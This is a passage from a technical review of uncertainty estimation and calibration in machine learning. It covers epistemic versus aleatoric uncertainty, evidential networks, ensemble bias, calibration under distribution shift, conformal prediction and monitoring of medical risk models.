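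Recognising ambiguity is the hard part. On AmbigQA, ordinary uncertainty scores separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of only about 0.54, against 0.73 for a classifier that used a model's internal states. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to look for ambiguity in a model's answers. "What is the tallest building in the world?" can have the same answer whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so the answers may hide the ambiguity. A model can also answer two rewordings of one clear question differently because it doesn't know the answer. The paper's method asks a model to list the possible meanings of a question without answering it. The resulting estimates were less confounded by lack of knowledge, and their AUROC over three benchmarks was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best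 method that used answers. An AUROC of 0.63 is still a weak basis for deciding when to ask a user for clarification.

Human labels of ambiguity are limited because a question that is ambiguous to a person may not be ambiguous to a model. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one. A model that has learned both answers should ask which film the user means. A model that has learned only the later one will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time, and its consistency will look like knowledge. To find which answers are available to a model, their method prompts the model to list candidates, write a more specific question for each, and answer those questions afresh. It keeps a candidate only if the model reliably gives that answer again.

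## Can a model's estimate of its own ignorance be validated?

A model's second-order distribution is its spread of plausible probabilities for an outcome. It should be narrow where the model has plenty of data and wide where the model has little. A clinic could use the width to decide which patients to refer, and a developer could use it to decide where to collect more data. But the width describes how far a reported risk may be from a patient's true risk, and the patient's single outcome doesn't reveal that distance.

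### Splitting a spread in two

Developers often get a second-order distribution from an *ensemble* or a *Bayesian* method. For an ensemble, they train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat the networks' predictions as the plausible values. Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a distribution over the network's possible weights, and shift it towards weights that fit the training data. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so developers approximate it, for example by running one network many times with random parts switched off (*Monte Carlo dropout*).

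An *evidential* network outputs the second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no outcome, it produces two positive numbers, a and b, which act like counts of past cases with and without the event. The average probability is a/(a + b), and larger counts mean a narrower spread. For example, counts of 2 and 8 give an average of 20% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, while counts of 200 and 800 give the same average with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

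With θ standing for any one of the plausible models, the variance of the prediction splits into two parts:

Var(y | x) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]).

Developers read the first term, the average noise variance that the models predict, as aleatoric uncertainty. They read the second, the variance of the models' predictions of the average outcome, as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three networks predict that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 8, 10 and 12 mmHg, each with a noise variance of 25. The aleatoric part is 25 and the epistemic part is 2.7, the variance of the three predictions.

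The formula also works for probabilities. If every member of an ensemble predicts 50%, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is zero. If half of them predict 10% and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16.

### A shared mistake looks like noise

The split goes wrong when the models agree on a wrong answer. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes the usual methods "fundamentally incomplete". A network that predicts both a value and its noise normally learns the noise from the squared errors around its own prediction. If the true average at some input is f, the network predicts g and the true noise variance is σ², then

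average of (y − g)² = σ² + (f − g)².

The network learns the sum of the noise variance and its own squared error as if it were all noise. Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3. The network then learns a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is ten times too large. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty estimate is close to zero.

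In this example, the total error bar is about the right size, so it would pass the z-score test. But a developer who trusts the split will conclude that the remaining error is random and that more data won't help, even though nine tenths of that error comes from a mistake a better model could avoid.

Shared mistakes are common because developers deliberately stop networks from following every training point too closely, a practice known as *regularisation*. It makes the networks agree more, but they may all miss the same sharp bend. Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial curve:

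y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, with a noise variance of x⁴.

For x between 0 and 0.4, the curve swings up and down more than seven times and has almost no noise. Above 0.4, it is smooth but noisy. The ten networks in an ensemble trained on points from this curve missed much of its true shape below 0.4, greatly overestimated the noise there and barely differed in their predictions. With 100 training points, the epistemic variance averaged 0.007 over the test set, while the systematic error averaged 0.147, or about 0.02 when squared. With 500 points, the epistemic variance fell to 0.004, but the systematic error was still 0.100.

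Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. In the example with a bias of 0.3, the evaluator could average the signed errors of ten neighbouring cases. The noise mostly cancels, leaving an average error of about 0.3 with a standard error of 0.03. This works only if the bias keeps the same sign across the neighbours. On a curve that swings as fast as the artificial one, positive and negative biases would cancel too.

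### What each method leaves out

The members of an ensemble can disagree too little even when they don't share a mistake. They all learn from the same training set, so their disagreement doesn't show how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this with a *reference distribution*. The evaluator draws many new datasets from the same source, trains a model on each and records how widely the predictions vary.

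Jiménez and colleagues also varied the random starting points, using 20 datasets with 10 starts each. On the artificial curve with 100 training points, the variance across these networks was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's estimate. They then made a similar comparison for predictions of trip duration, using 1.2 million New York taxi trips divided into 100 separate training sets. The ensemble's average variance estimate was 0.0083, compared with a reference of 0.0129. Random starts alone accounted for 0.0096 of the reference, so the ensemble roughly matched that part but missed the variation between datasets.

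The reference distribution isn't the true epistemic uncertainty either. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that no such ground truth exists, because epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data. A more flexible model has more of it on the same training set. The method also needs a lot of data. A hospital that split data from 5,000 patients into 20 training sets would learn how unstable a model trained on 250 patients is, which is weak evidence of how unstable a model trained on all 5,000 would be.

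Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- *Approximation error*: the model is too simple to represent the truth.
- *Estimation bias*: limited data and regularisation push the predictions systematically off target.
- *Data uncertainty*: another sample of training cases would have given a different model.
- *Procedural uncertainty*: so would another random start.
- *Distributional uncertainty*: conditions in use differ from those in training.

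No family of methods covers them all:

| Method | What its spread mainly reflects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on one dataset | Random starts | Data uncertainty, bias |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | Random starts and part of the data uncertainty | Cases absent from the original data, bias |
| Bayesian approximations | The prior and, often, variations on a single good solution | Other good solutions, bias |
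| Evidential network | A penalty that the developers choose | Data and procedural uncertainty, bias |
| Distance from the training data | How unfamiliar the input is | Data and procedural uncertainty, bias |

A developer can also train a second model to predict the main model's errors on held-out cases. Its predictions respond to bias, but they also include noise, and the developer would have to know how much noise to subtract to isolate the epistemic part.

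Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but their results don't support this for every method. On the taxi data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Bayesian method, gave a variance of 0.115, nine times the reference. On the artificial curve with 100 points, another Bayesian approximation produced an estimate of 4.2, compared with a reference of 0.041, and its bias was far too small to explain the difference.

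### Outcomes do not teach a network its spread

Evidential networks are attractive because they need only one network and one run per prediction, but they have to learn the width of the spread from outcomes. Counts of 2 and 8 imply the same 20% chance for the next patient as counts of 200 and 800, but with a wider spread. If developers train the network on the log loss of the average probability, both outputs get the same score on every patient, so training doesn't favour either. Jürgens and colleagues found that repeated training runs on identical data could produce very different spreads.

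Developers can instead average the loss over the whole distribution, but then any spread makes the score worse. For the Brier score, if the reported distribution has mean m and variance v,

average of (θ − y)² = (m − y)² + v,

where θ is now a probability drawn from the distribution. The best choice is always v = 0, even after ten patients. To stop the spread from collapsing, developers add a penalty for narrow distributions and choose its strength, λ. Jürgens and colleagues show that this amounts to fixing a total budget of uncertainty for the training cases. On an artificial task with known probabilities, they compared the resulting spreads with a reference distribution from 100 fresh datasets. The spreads were wrong at every value of λ they tried.

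Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a large group of these methods would learn from unlimited data. If the true probability is p, the counts approach

1 + p/λ and 1 + (1 − p)/λ.

For a true risk of 20% and λ = 0.1, the counts are 3 and 9, which give a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With λ = 0.01, the counts are 21 and 81, and the standard deviation is 4 points. More data would not narrow either spread. When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on more images, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

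A better loss function may not solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss function that rewards an honest spread the way the Brier score rewards an honest probability.

Suppose one forecaster is certain that the chance of an event is 50%, and another thinks it is either 10% or 90%, with equal odds. Both expect the event half the time, so if a penalty depends only on the report and one outcome, they expect the same penalty for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and no such penalty can make each of them prefer to report their own belief.

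Higher-order calibration relies on repeated labels because two independent outcomes for the same case would distinguish between the two beliefs. Bengs and colleagues argue that with only one outcome per case, a second-order distribution has to start from a prior, and that prior then influences the model's uncertainty estimate.

As a partial fix, Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their tests, this spread did shrink as the amount of data grew. Training the extra networks takes longer, and the spread still doesn't reflect any bias the networks share.

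### Two numbers that rise and fall together

If splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts worked, the two parts would often be high for different cases. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet photographs in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using the 12 methods in their benchmark that produce a second-order distribution. For every method, the two parts ranked the photographs in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99.

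Some correlation between a model's estimates of ambiguity and of its own ignorance is natural, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The way the two estimates are calculated probably adds to it, since both have to be small when every member of an ensemble is 99% sure of the same answer.

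Combining two separate methods, the ordinary uncertainty of a standard network and the *Mahalanobis method*, gave a much lower correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis scores were unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about a photograph, and they were the best in the benchmark at picking out artificially corrupted photographs.

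A low correlation is promising, but it shows only that two scores measure different things. The outputs of two random number generators would also have a correlation of about zero. The Mahalanobis method also had an advantage because it was the only one trained on the same corruptions, at the same strength, as in the test. The advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

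Nobody can observe a model's true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers usually test an estimate by how well it performs on some task. Most often, they mix familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones and check whether the unfamiliar ones get higher uncertainty, for example by showing pictures of house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method gave much higher uncertainty to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and presents this gap as a demonstration of "well-calibrated uncertainty estimates".

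The AUROC, the usual score for this task, can't show whether a model's epistemic variances are the right size, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. Multiplying every variance by 100 would leave the score unchanged.

For example, Shen and colleagues found that evidential networks generally got better at detecting unfamiliar images as λ got smaller. Reducing λ makes the counts for familiar images very large, which widens the gap between them and the counts for unfamiliar images. A developer can therefore improve the test result by reducing λ, even though the reported uncertainty still doesn't depend on how much data the network was trained on. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs than as measures of uncertainty.

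Unfamiliarity also differs from ignorance. On the left of the artificial curve, the networks were wrong about inputs from the same source as their training data, and a model can also be right about an input unlike any it has seen. The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the evaluator picks, as Jiménez and colleagues point out. Pictures of house numbers are easy to tell from pictures of animals, but a hospital is more likely to encounter images from a slightly different scanner.

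A good detector of unfamiliar inputs is still useful. A car could hand control to the driver when the camera image looks unlike anything in training, and only the detector's ranking and cutoff matter for that. Engineers would need to test the detector on the kinds of unfamiliar scenes they expect the car to encounter. But success at detecting these scenes is no evidence that a reported risk of 20% is accurate to within 5 percentage points.

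### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a way to check second-order distributions against ordinary outcomes. Let Ψ be one particular distribution that the model might report, and m its mean. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model is *epistemically calibrated* if

P(Y = 1 | the model reports Ψ) = m, for every Ψ.

Hoarau's condition is stricter than calibration of the average probability. Suppose a model reports an average risk of 20% for 1,000 patients, half with a narrow spread and half with a wide one. If 10% of the narrow-spread patients and 30% of the wide-spread patients fall ill, the overall rate is 20%. The model then passes the ordinary check but fails Hoarau's condition in both halves.

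Hoarau also proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the event rate equals the mean however wide the distribution is. In selective prediction, patients with a wide spread are therefore no more likely to get a wrong answer than others with the same mean risk, so referring them first would not prevent more errors. The spread might still show where more data would change the model's probabilities.

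Hoarau then restates the condition so that the variance appears in it. Let r be the observed frequency among cases that receive Ψ, and let φ be a probability drawn from Ψ. The model is epistemically calibrated if

average of (r − φ)² = variance of Ψ.

This condition requires only that r = m, because the left side equals (r − m)² plus the variance of Ψ, and the variance cancels. It therefore doesn't test whether the spread has the right size. A developer could halve every standard deviation while keeping the means, and the model would be exactly as well calibrated as before.

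The *expected epistemic calibration error* (EECE) measures the gap between the two sides. The evaluator groups cases for which the ensemble members gave similar sets of predictions, computes the absolute gap in each group and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In a coarse group, some of the disagreement between members averages out, so the variance doesn't cancel completely. The remainder disappears as the groups get finer, but fine groups need a lot of data because the number of possible combinations of predictions grows quickly with the number of members. On a simple artificial task with 10,000 test cases, about 200 groups worked well.

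Hoarau tested several methods on two overlapping clouds of points. Bayesian logistic regression, whose assumptions fit this task, was almost perfectly calibrated. A *random forest*, an ensemble of decision trees, did worst among the methods suited to the test. Its EECE fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50.

The task was to say whether a small photograph belonged to a given category, and it was repeated for ten categories. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network had errors of 0.01 or less, while the random forest's was about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had an error of 0.00 for nine categories and 0.24 for trucks.

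These errors are squared, so a score that rounds to 0.00 still allows a typical gap of up to 7 percentage points between reported and observed frequencies. The task also makes low errors easy to get. A tenth of the photographs belong to any one category, so a model that always reports 10%, with any fixed spread, would have an error close to zero. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, and most of the methods were right 88% to 94% of the time.

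### What a safety engineer could claim

Hoarau describes this result as complementary to the argument about bias. The two are compatible because Jiménez and colleagues compare the model's prediction with the true probability for each input, while Hoarau compares it with the average frequency among all inputs that get the same report.

The earlier blood test separates 100 patients with a 55% risk from 900 with a 5% risk. Suppose an ensemble receives the test result as an input, but every member does not use it and predicts a 10% risk for every patient. Since 10% of the patients are ill, the epistemic calibration error is zero. Yet the predictions are wrong by 45 percentage points for the 100 high-risk patients and by 5 points for the rest, while the ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero for all of them.

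An engineer whose model passes Hoarau's test on enough cases can claim that its average probabilities matched the observed frequencies, including among cases with unusually wide or narrow spreads. She can't claim that a reported range of 15% to 25% is likely to contain a particular patient's true risk. She could also run a simpler version of the test by taking the cases with an average near 20% and comparing the event rate in the half with the widest spreads to the rate in the other half.

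Comparison with a reference distribution supports the different claim that the reported variance covers how much predictions vary across random starts and training samples, for a model of this kind and a dataset of this size. A regulator can use this to judge how stable the prediction is, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. The engineer should therefore say which sources of uncertainty her estimate includes and report her search for bias separately.

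To claim that the spread of a model's predictions is the right size, an evaluator needs cases where she knows the true probability or can observe several independent outcomes. She also needs a reason to think that the model's errors on those cases resemble its errors in use. If she has neither, she can still use the model's estimate of its ignorance to rank cases, for instance to choose which scans experts should label next. If she uses it to decide when the model should abstain, she should base the cutoff on error rates from held-out cases.

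## Does calibration measured before deployment survive a change of conditions?

Calibration measured before deployment often doesn't hold when conditions change. A test on held-out data shows that a model's probabilities matched the outcomes for one set of patients, machines and treatments. These will be different at another hospital or after several years of use. Researchers call this *distribution shift*, and its effect on calibration depends on what has changed.

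### Three kinds of shift

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a model gives every patient a 20% risk, although the true risk is 10% for younger patients and 30% for older ones. At a hospital with equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated. At a hospital where 90% of patients are older, 28% of them have the disease, so the model's 20% is too low, although no patient's risk has changed. A model that reported the exact p(y|x) would stay calibrated, but a good calibration result at the first hospital doesn't show that a model does this. (Some authors, including Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, use the term for any change in the inputs, whether or not p(y|x) also changes.)

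In *label shift*, the outcome rate changes, but patients with the disease still look like earlier patients with the disease. Suppose developers build a model at a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, and a screening programme then uses it on a population where 5% do. The odds of disease before anyone looks at the scan fall from 1:4 to 1:19, a factor of 0.21. The model still outputs 50% for a scan that now means a 17% risk, and its other probabilities are too high as well.

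In *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome changes in some other way. If patients with a certain record have a 20% risk of death and a new treatment halves it, the correct prediction becomes 10%. The patients' records look the same as before, so nobody could detect the change without following them up.

### A correction with one number

The most common way to recalibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. It divides the network's raw score z for each answer by a constant T before converting the scores to probabilities:

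probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Developers choose the temperature T, which divides the network's scores, to give the lowest log loss on held-out cases. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing its top answer. For example, if two diagnoses have scores of 4 and 0, the network is 98% confident in the first at T = 1 and 88% confident at T = 2. If it is right about 88% of the time on such cases, setting T = 2 corrects its overconfidence on them.

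Suppose another hospital's scans are blurrier. The network still produces scores of 4 and 0 for some of them, but it is right on only 70% of those. The T of 2 reflects how overconfident the network was on the old scans. The correct T for these cases would be 4.7, but the developers cannot find that out without outcomes from the new hospital.

### Photographs with increasing damage

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes as test data become less like the training data. They took two standard collections of photographs and damaged the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. The table shows the ECE for the smaller photographs. A quarter of the damaged versions had an ECE below the first figure, and a quarter had one above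 the last:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling had lower error than no correction at all three quartiles. It also beat the ensemble at the lower quartile, but its error at the upper quartile was much larger than the ensemble's. A developer who tested only on lightly damaged pictures would therefore have chosen the method that did worse on heavily damaged ones. On the larger photographs, the upper-quartile error was 0.129 for temperature scaling and 0.053 for the ensemble. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, while doubling the width of a single network gave none.

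The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. In the text experiment, a network learned to sort messages into ten newsgroup topics and was then given messages on ten others. None of its possible answers was right, so it should have been unsure. Temperature scaling hardly increased its uncertainty, and only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new topics. In another experiment, which involved predicting whether people would click on an advertisement, the researchers replaced some of the input data at random. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for no correction. The ensemble didn't improve calibration either, with an ECE of 0.100, although it had the better Brier score.

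### Error bars on eight kinds of image

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, ran a similar test for numerical predictions. Their benchmark has eight image datasets, two of them computer-generated, plus two extra versions of each generated one. They tested ten methods. Before each test, they adjusted the 90% intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values for held-out images like the training images. They then measured coverage on the test images:

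| What the model estimates | How the test images differ | Conformal prediction | Ensemble of five networks | Range for five common methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells (generated) | No difference | 91% | 90% | 90–91% |
| Number of cells (generated) | 1–200 cells instead of 51–150 | 55% | 59% | 50–59% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other patients, chosen at random | 89% | 87% | 87–89% |
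| Wealth of a region | Other African countries | 87% | 87% | 82–87% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Australia instead of Austria | 71% | 82% | 71–82% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Filled instead of contracted | 60% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Another institution's samples | 84% | 55% | 55–84% |
| Area of buildings | Rural Austria instead of two US cities | 64% | 81% | 64–81% |

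(The ensemble here consists of networks that each predict a value and its variance.)

The second row understates how often the intervals miss outside the training range. If the cell counts are spread evenly, about half of the test images fall inside that range. If coverage for those images is still 90%, the intervals contain the true value for only 10% to 28% of the others.

Conformal prediction did badly on several datasets because the test images were not exchangeable with the calibration images. No method was best on every dataset. Of the five methods, conformal prediction had the lowest coverage on skin lesions and the highest on tissue, where the ensemble had the lowest.

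The other five methods could reject some images instead of making a prediction. The best one measured how much an image's internal features differed from those of the training images. On the generated pictures of 1 to 200 cells, it raised one network's coverage from 54% to 89% by rejecting 46% of the images. On the heart images, it rejected 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. Gustafsson and colleagues repeatedly found that rejecting images worked almost perfectly on generated images but helped little on real ones, and they could not explain why.

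### Have foundation models closed the gap?

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to a particular task. Its training data cover many more conditions than one hospital's records, so one might expect its calibration to survive a change of hospital better than that of a model trained only on those records.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that calibration measured before deployment does survive a change of conditions. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them under real changes. For instance, models trained on images from one make of mammography scanner were tested on images from other makes, and models trained on tissue samples from three hospitals were tested on samples from two more. Networks adapted from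 foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. After further tests, the researchers attributed this to the broader training rather than the size of the networks. Combining three models in an ensemble also improved calibration.

Methods designed for shifted data did not necessarily beat simpler ones. One surprisingly effective method was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the images used to choose T, labelling every answer as equally likely for them. This probably works by raising T, which lowers the model's confidence on all images and so helps if the model is overconfident at the new hospital. It would also explain why calibration on the original data often got worse. For ensembles, this method often worsened calibration on the shifted data too.

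*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested models that match medical images with written descriptions. Calibration mostly got worse when the models moved to other collections of retinal photographs, tissue images or chest X-rays. The study also ranked seven calibration methods on the original data and again on the shifted data. Across 30 comparisons, the rank correlation averaged −0.06. A single comparison of only seven methods is weak evidence, but an average so close to zero suggests that the best method at one hospital is no more likely than any other to be the best at the next.

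Training on medical images generally helped, but one medical model, MedCLIP, was among the worst calibrated on X-rays. In pathology, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) that foundation models still give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which the same slides were scanned on several scanners. Calibration changed with the scanner even when the models ranked cases about equally well across scanners, and larger models were not reliably more robust. A hospital that checked only the AUROC after buying a new scanner could therefore miss a change in calibration.

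The evidence for ensembles is mixed as well. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that simple uncertainty scores from a single model did better than an ensemble on two collections of chest X-rays. In July 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still listed calibration under shift as an open research problem.

Coverage can fall far below its target when the data source changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports prediction sets for kidney disease that had a 90% coverage target but reached only 22% to 25% on records from another source. One model's sets each contained a single answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

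### When errors at different hospitals cancel

Average coverage can hide failures at individual hospitals, just as it can hide poor coverage for one group of patients. Coverage that is too high at some hospitals can offset coverage that is too low at others.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement in calibration that shrank when it was measured within each hospital. The researchers predicted which patients would die, using 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 US hospitals, and calibrated separately for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. They then measured the gap between actual and target coverage in whichever group was further from the target. With all test patients pooled, separate calibration reduced this gap by 2.1 percentage points for a simple statistical model and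 1.2 points for a neural network. When they calculated the gap within each hospital and then averaged, the reductions were only 0.7 and 0.1 points. For a third model, the reduction became a slight increase, though chance could explain that. An evaluator with data from several hospitals should therefore report coverage for each of them.

### Changes that nobody thought to test

A shift benchmark covers only the changes that its designers thought of and could find data for. Blurring a photograph of a cat doesn't change its correct label, so tests that corrupt images in this way can't show what happens when the right answer for an input changes. Ulmer and colleagues argue that good results on artificially corrupted data don't guarantee good results in a hospital. Their example is COVID-19, which brought combinations of symptoms that may have been absent from all earlier training data. *Beyond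 Overconfidence* (2025) also warns that real shifts are often more complex than artificial corruption.

Test designers also choose how large the shift is. Few clinics would calibrate a model on contracted hearts and use it only on filled ones, so the 60% coverage in that test doesn't predict coverage in an ordinary clinic. The test shows that coverage can fall sharply, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in practice.

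Real datasets usually differ in several ways at once. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanners, the patients and the disease rate all differed between the two collections. A model's failure on the second collection doesn't show which of these differences caused it, or whether the model would fail at a third hospital where only one of them is present.

The number of hospitals also matters more than the number of scans. Suppose a model stays calibrated at all five hospitals in a random sample. Even if each hospital supplied a million scans, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model would be miscalibrated at fewer than 45% of the hospitals in the population sampled. She couldn't draw that conclusion if the five hospitals had volunteered because they had good equipment.

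### Reweighting the old cases

If the inputs have changed but p(y|x) has not, developers can make the old calibration cases resemble the new patients by giving them different weights. In *weighted conformal prediction*, each old case gets the weight

w(x) = how common x is among new patients / how common x is among old patients.

In the earlier blood-pressure example, the model's errors were larger for older patients, and the 90% interval, calibrated on equal numbers of younger and older patients, was the prediction ± about 17 mmHg. At a hospital where 90% of patients are older, this interval covers only about 82% of patients. The developers therefore give each older calibration patient a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each younger one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The interval widens to about ±21 mmHg, and average coverage returns to 90%.

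This calculation needs no outcomes from the new hospital, but it assumes that the relation between input and outcome is the same at both hospitals, that the weights are accurate, and that every kind of patient at the new hospital also appears in the old data. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) recommends this method for brain scans from different machines. The last assumption is doubtful there, because the images from a new scanner may all look unlike the old ones, leaving no similar old cases to give more weight to.

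To correct for label shift, the screening programme in the earlier example can multiply the odds in each of the model's reports by 0.21, which turns a probability of 50% into 17%. To do this, the programme must know its own disease rate, and its patients with the disease must resemble those at the specialist clinic. If screening finds tumours earlier, when they are smaller, the correction will be wrong.

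Developers can also try to prepare a model for shifts before they occur. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) draw many small samples from the training data, each with a different mix of cases, and train a Bayesian model to adjust its uncertainty to the difference between training and test inputs. They report better calibration than existing methods. Like weighting, the method is meant for covariate shift. The samples contain only cases the developers already have, so they don't include the effect of a new treatment.

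### Recalibrating on new cases

A more direct remedy is to collect outcomes at the new hospital and recalibrate. Mehrtens and colleagues found that conformal coverage fell short on lymph-node tissue images from a new source, and that calibrating on 1,000 labelled images from that source restored it. Developers can also use outcomes from the new hospital to choose a new temperature.

Recalibration works even if p(y|x) has changed, which is a major advantage over weighting, but the labelled cases must be representative of future patients. A hospital that labels only its clearest scans will get intervals that are too narrow for the others. The new calibration will become outdated if conditions change again.

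*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, recalibrates after every outcome. It adjusts the miss rate α that it uses to build the next interval:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009 and so widens the next interval. Each success raises α by 0.001. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%, however the data change.

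That guarantee holds only on average over time. Coverage can be too low for weeks after a new scanner arrives and too high later, yet still average 90% in the long run. The method may also have to report infinitely wide intervals to make up for earlier misses. In its basic form, it needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction.

### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

Many medical outcomes take much longer than that. If a hospital predicts the risk of death within 30 days for 20 new patients a day, it makes 600 predictions before it knows the outcome of the first. For five-year cancer survival, even the latest calibration check describes patients from five years ago. Monitoring with delayed outcomes therefore relies on conditions changing slowly compared with the delay.

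Once outcomes are known, a large drop in coverage is easy to detect. An alarm triggered when 90% intervals miss the true value for four or more of ten patients would almost certainly catch a fall to 25% coverage, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. Detecting a smaller drop takes more patients. With 100 patients, an alarm triggered at 16 or more misses would catch a fall to 80% coverage about 87% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 4%. Checking every week would produce more false alarms unless the hospital raised the number of misses that triggers the alarm.

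While they wait, hospitals can monitor the inputs, since a sudden change in patients' ages or image brightness shows up immediately. But some changes are harmless. Slavutsky and Blei point out that a model trained only on cases near the boundary between two answers may do well on more extreme cases, while one trained only on extreme cases may do badly near the boundary. Monitoring the inputs also can't detect concept shift.

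A model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably show that conditions have changed either. Ulmer and colleagues trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care. When they multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, most of the networks became less uncertain. They also left groups of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy or those with planned admissions. When they tested the networks on these groups, they could identify only the newborns from the uncertainty scores.

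Even complete follow-up can mislead if doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deterioration without treatment, and early treatment prevents half of these cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates on these outcomes, the model will give similar patients a 20% risk, and doctors may stop giving the treatment that halved the risk. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it, which requires either a comparison group or assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat.

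## What evidence would justify relying on an uncertainty estimate?

The evidence needed to justify relying on an uncertainty estimate depends on how people or machines use it and what happens when it is wrong. An expected calibration error of 0.03 may be fine for a model that sorts a radiologist's reading list but far too high for one that decides which scans no radiologist will see. Safety engineers therefore first identify the possible harm, then choose tests based on it.

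### From harm to requirement

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual steps. Engineers identify each hazard, judge its likelihood and severity, choose safeguards, specify how well each safeguard must perform, and test the system against those requirements. They often present the result as a *safety case*, a structured argument in which evidence supports every claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses this approach.

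In a hospital, the claim might be that fewer than 2 in 1,000 patients whom the model clears have the disease. Claiming that the model is well calibrated would not be enough, because that claim includes neither a harm nor a limit on how often it occurs.

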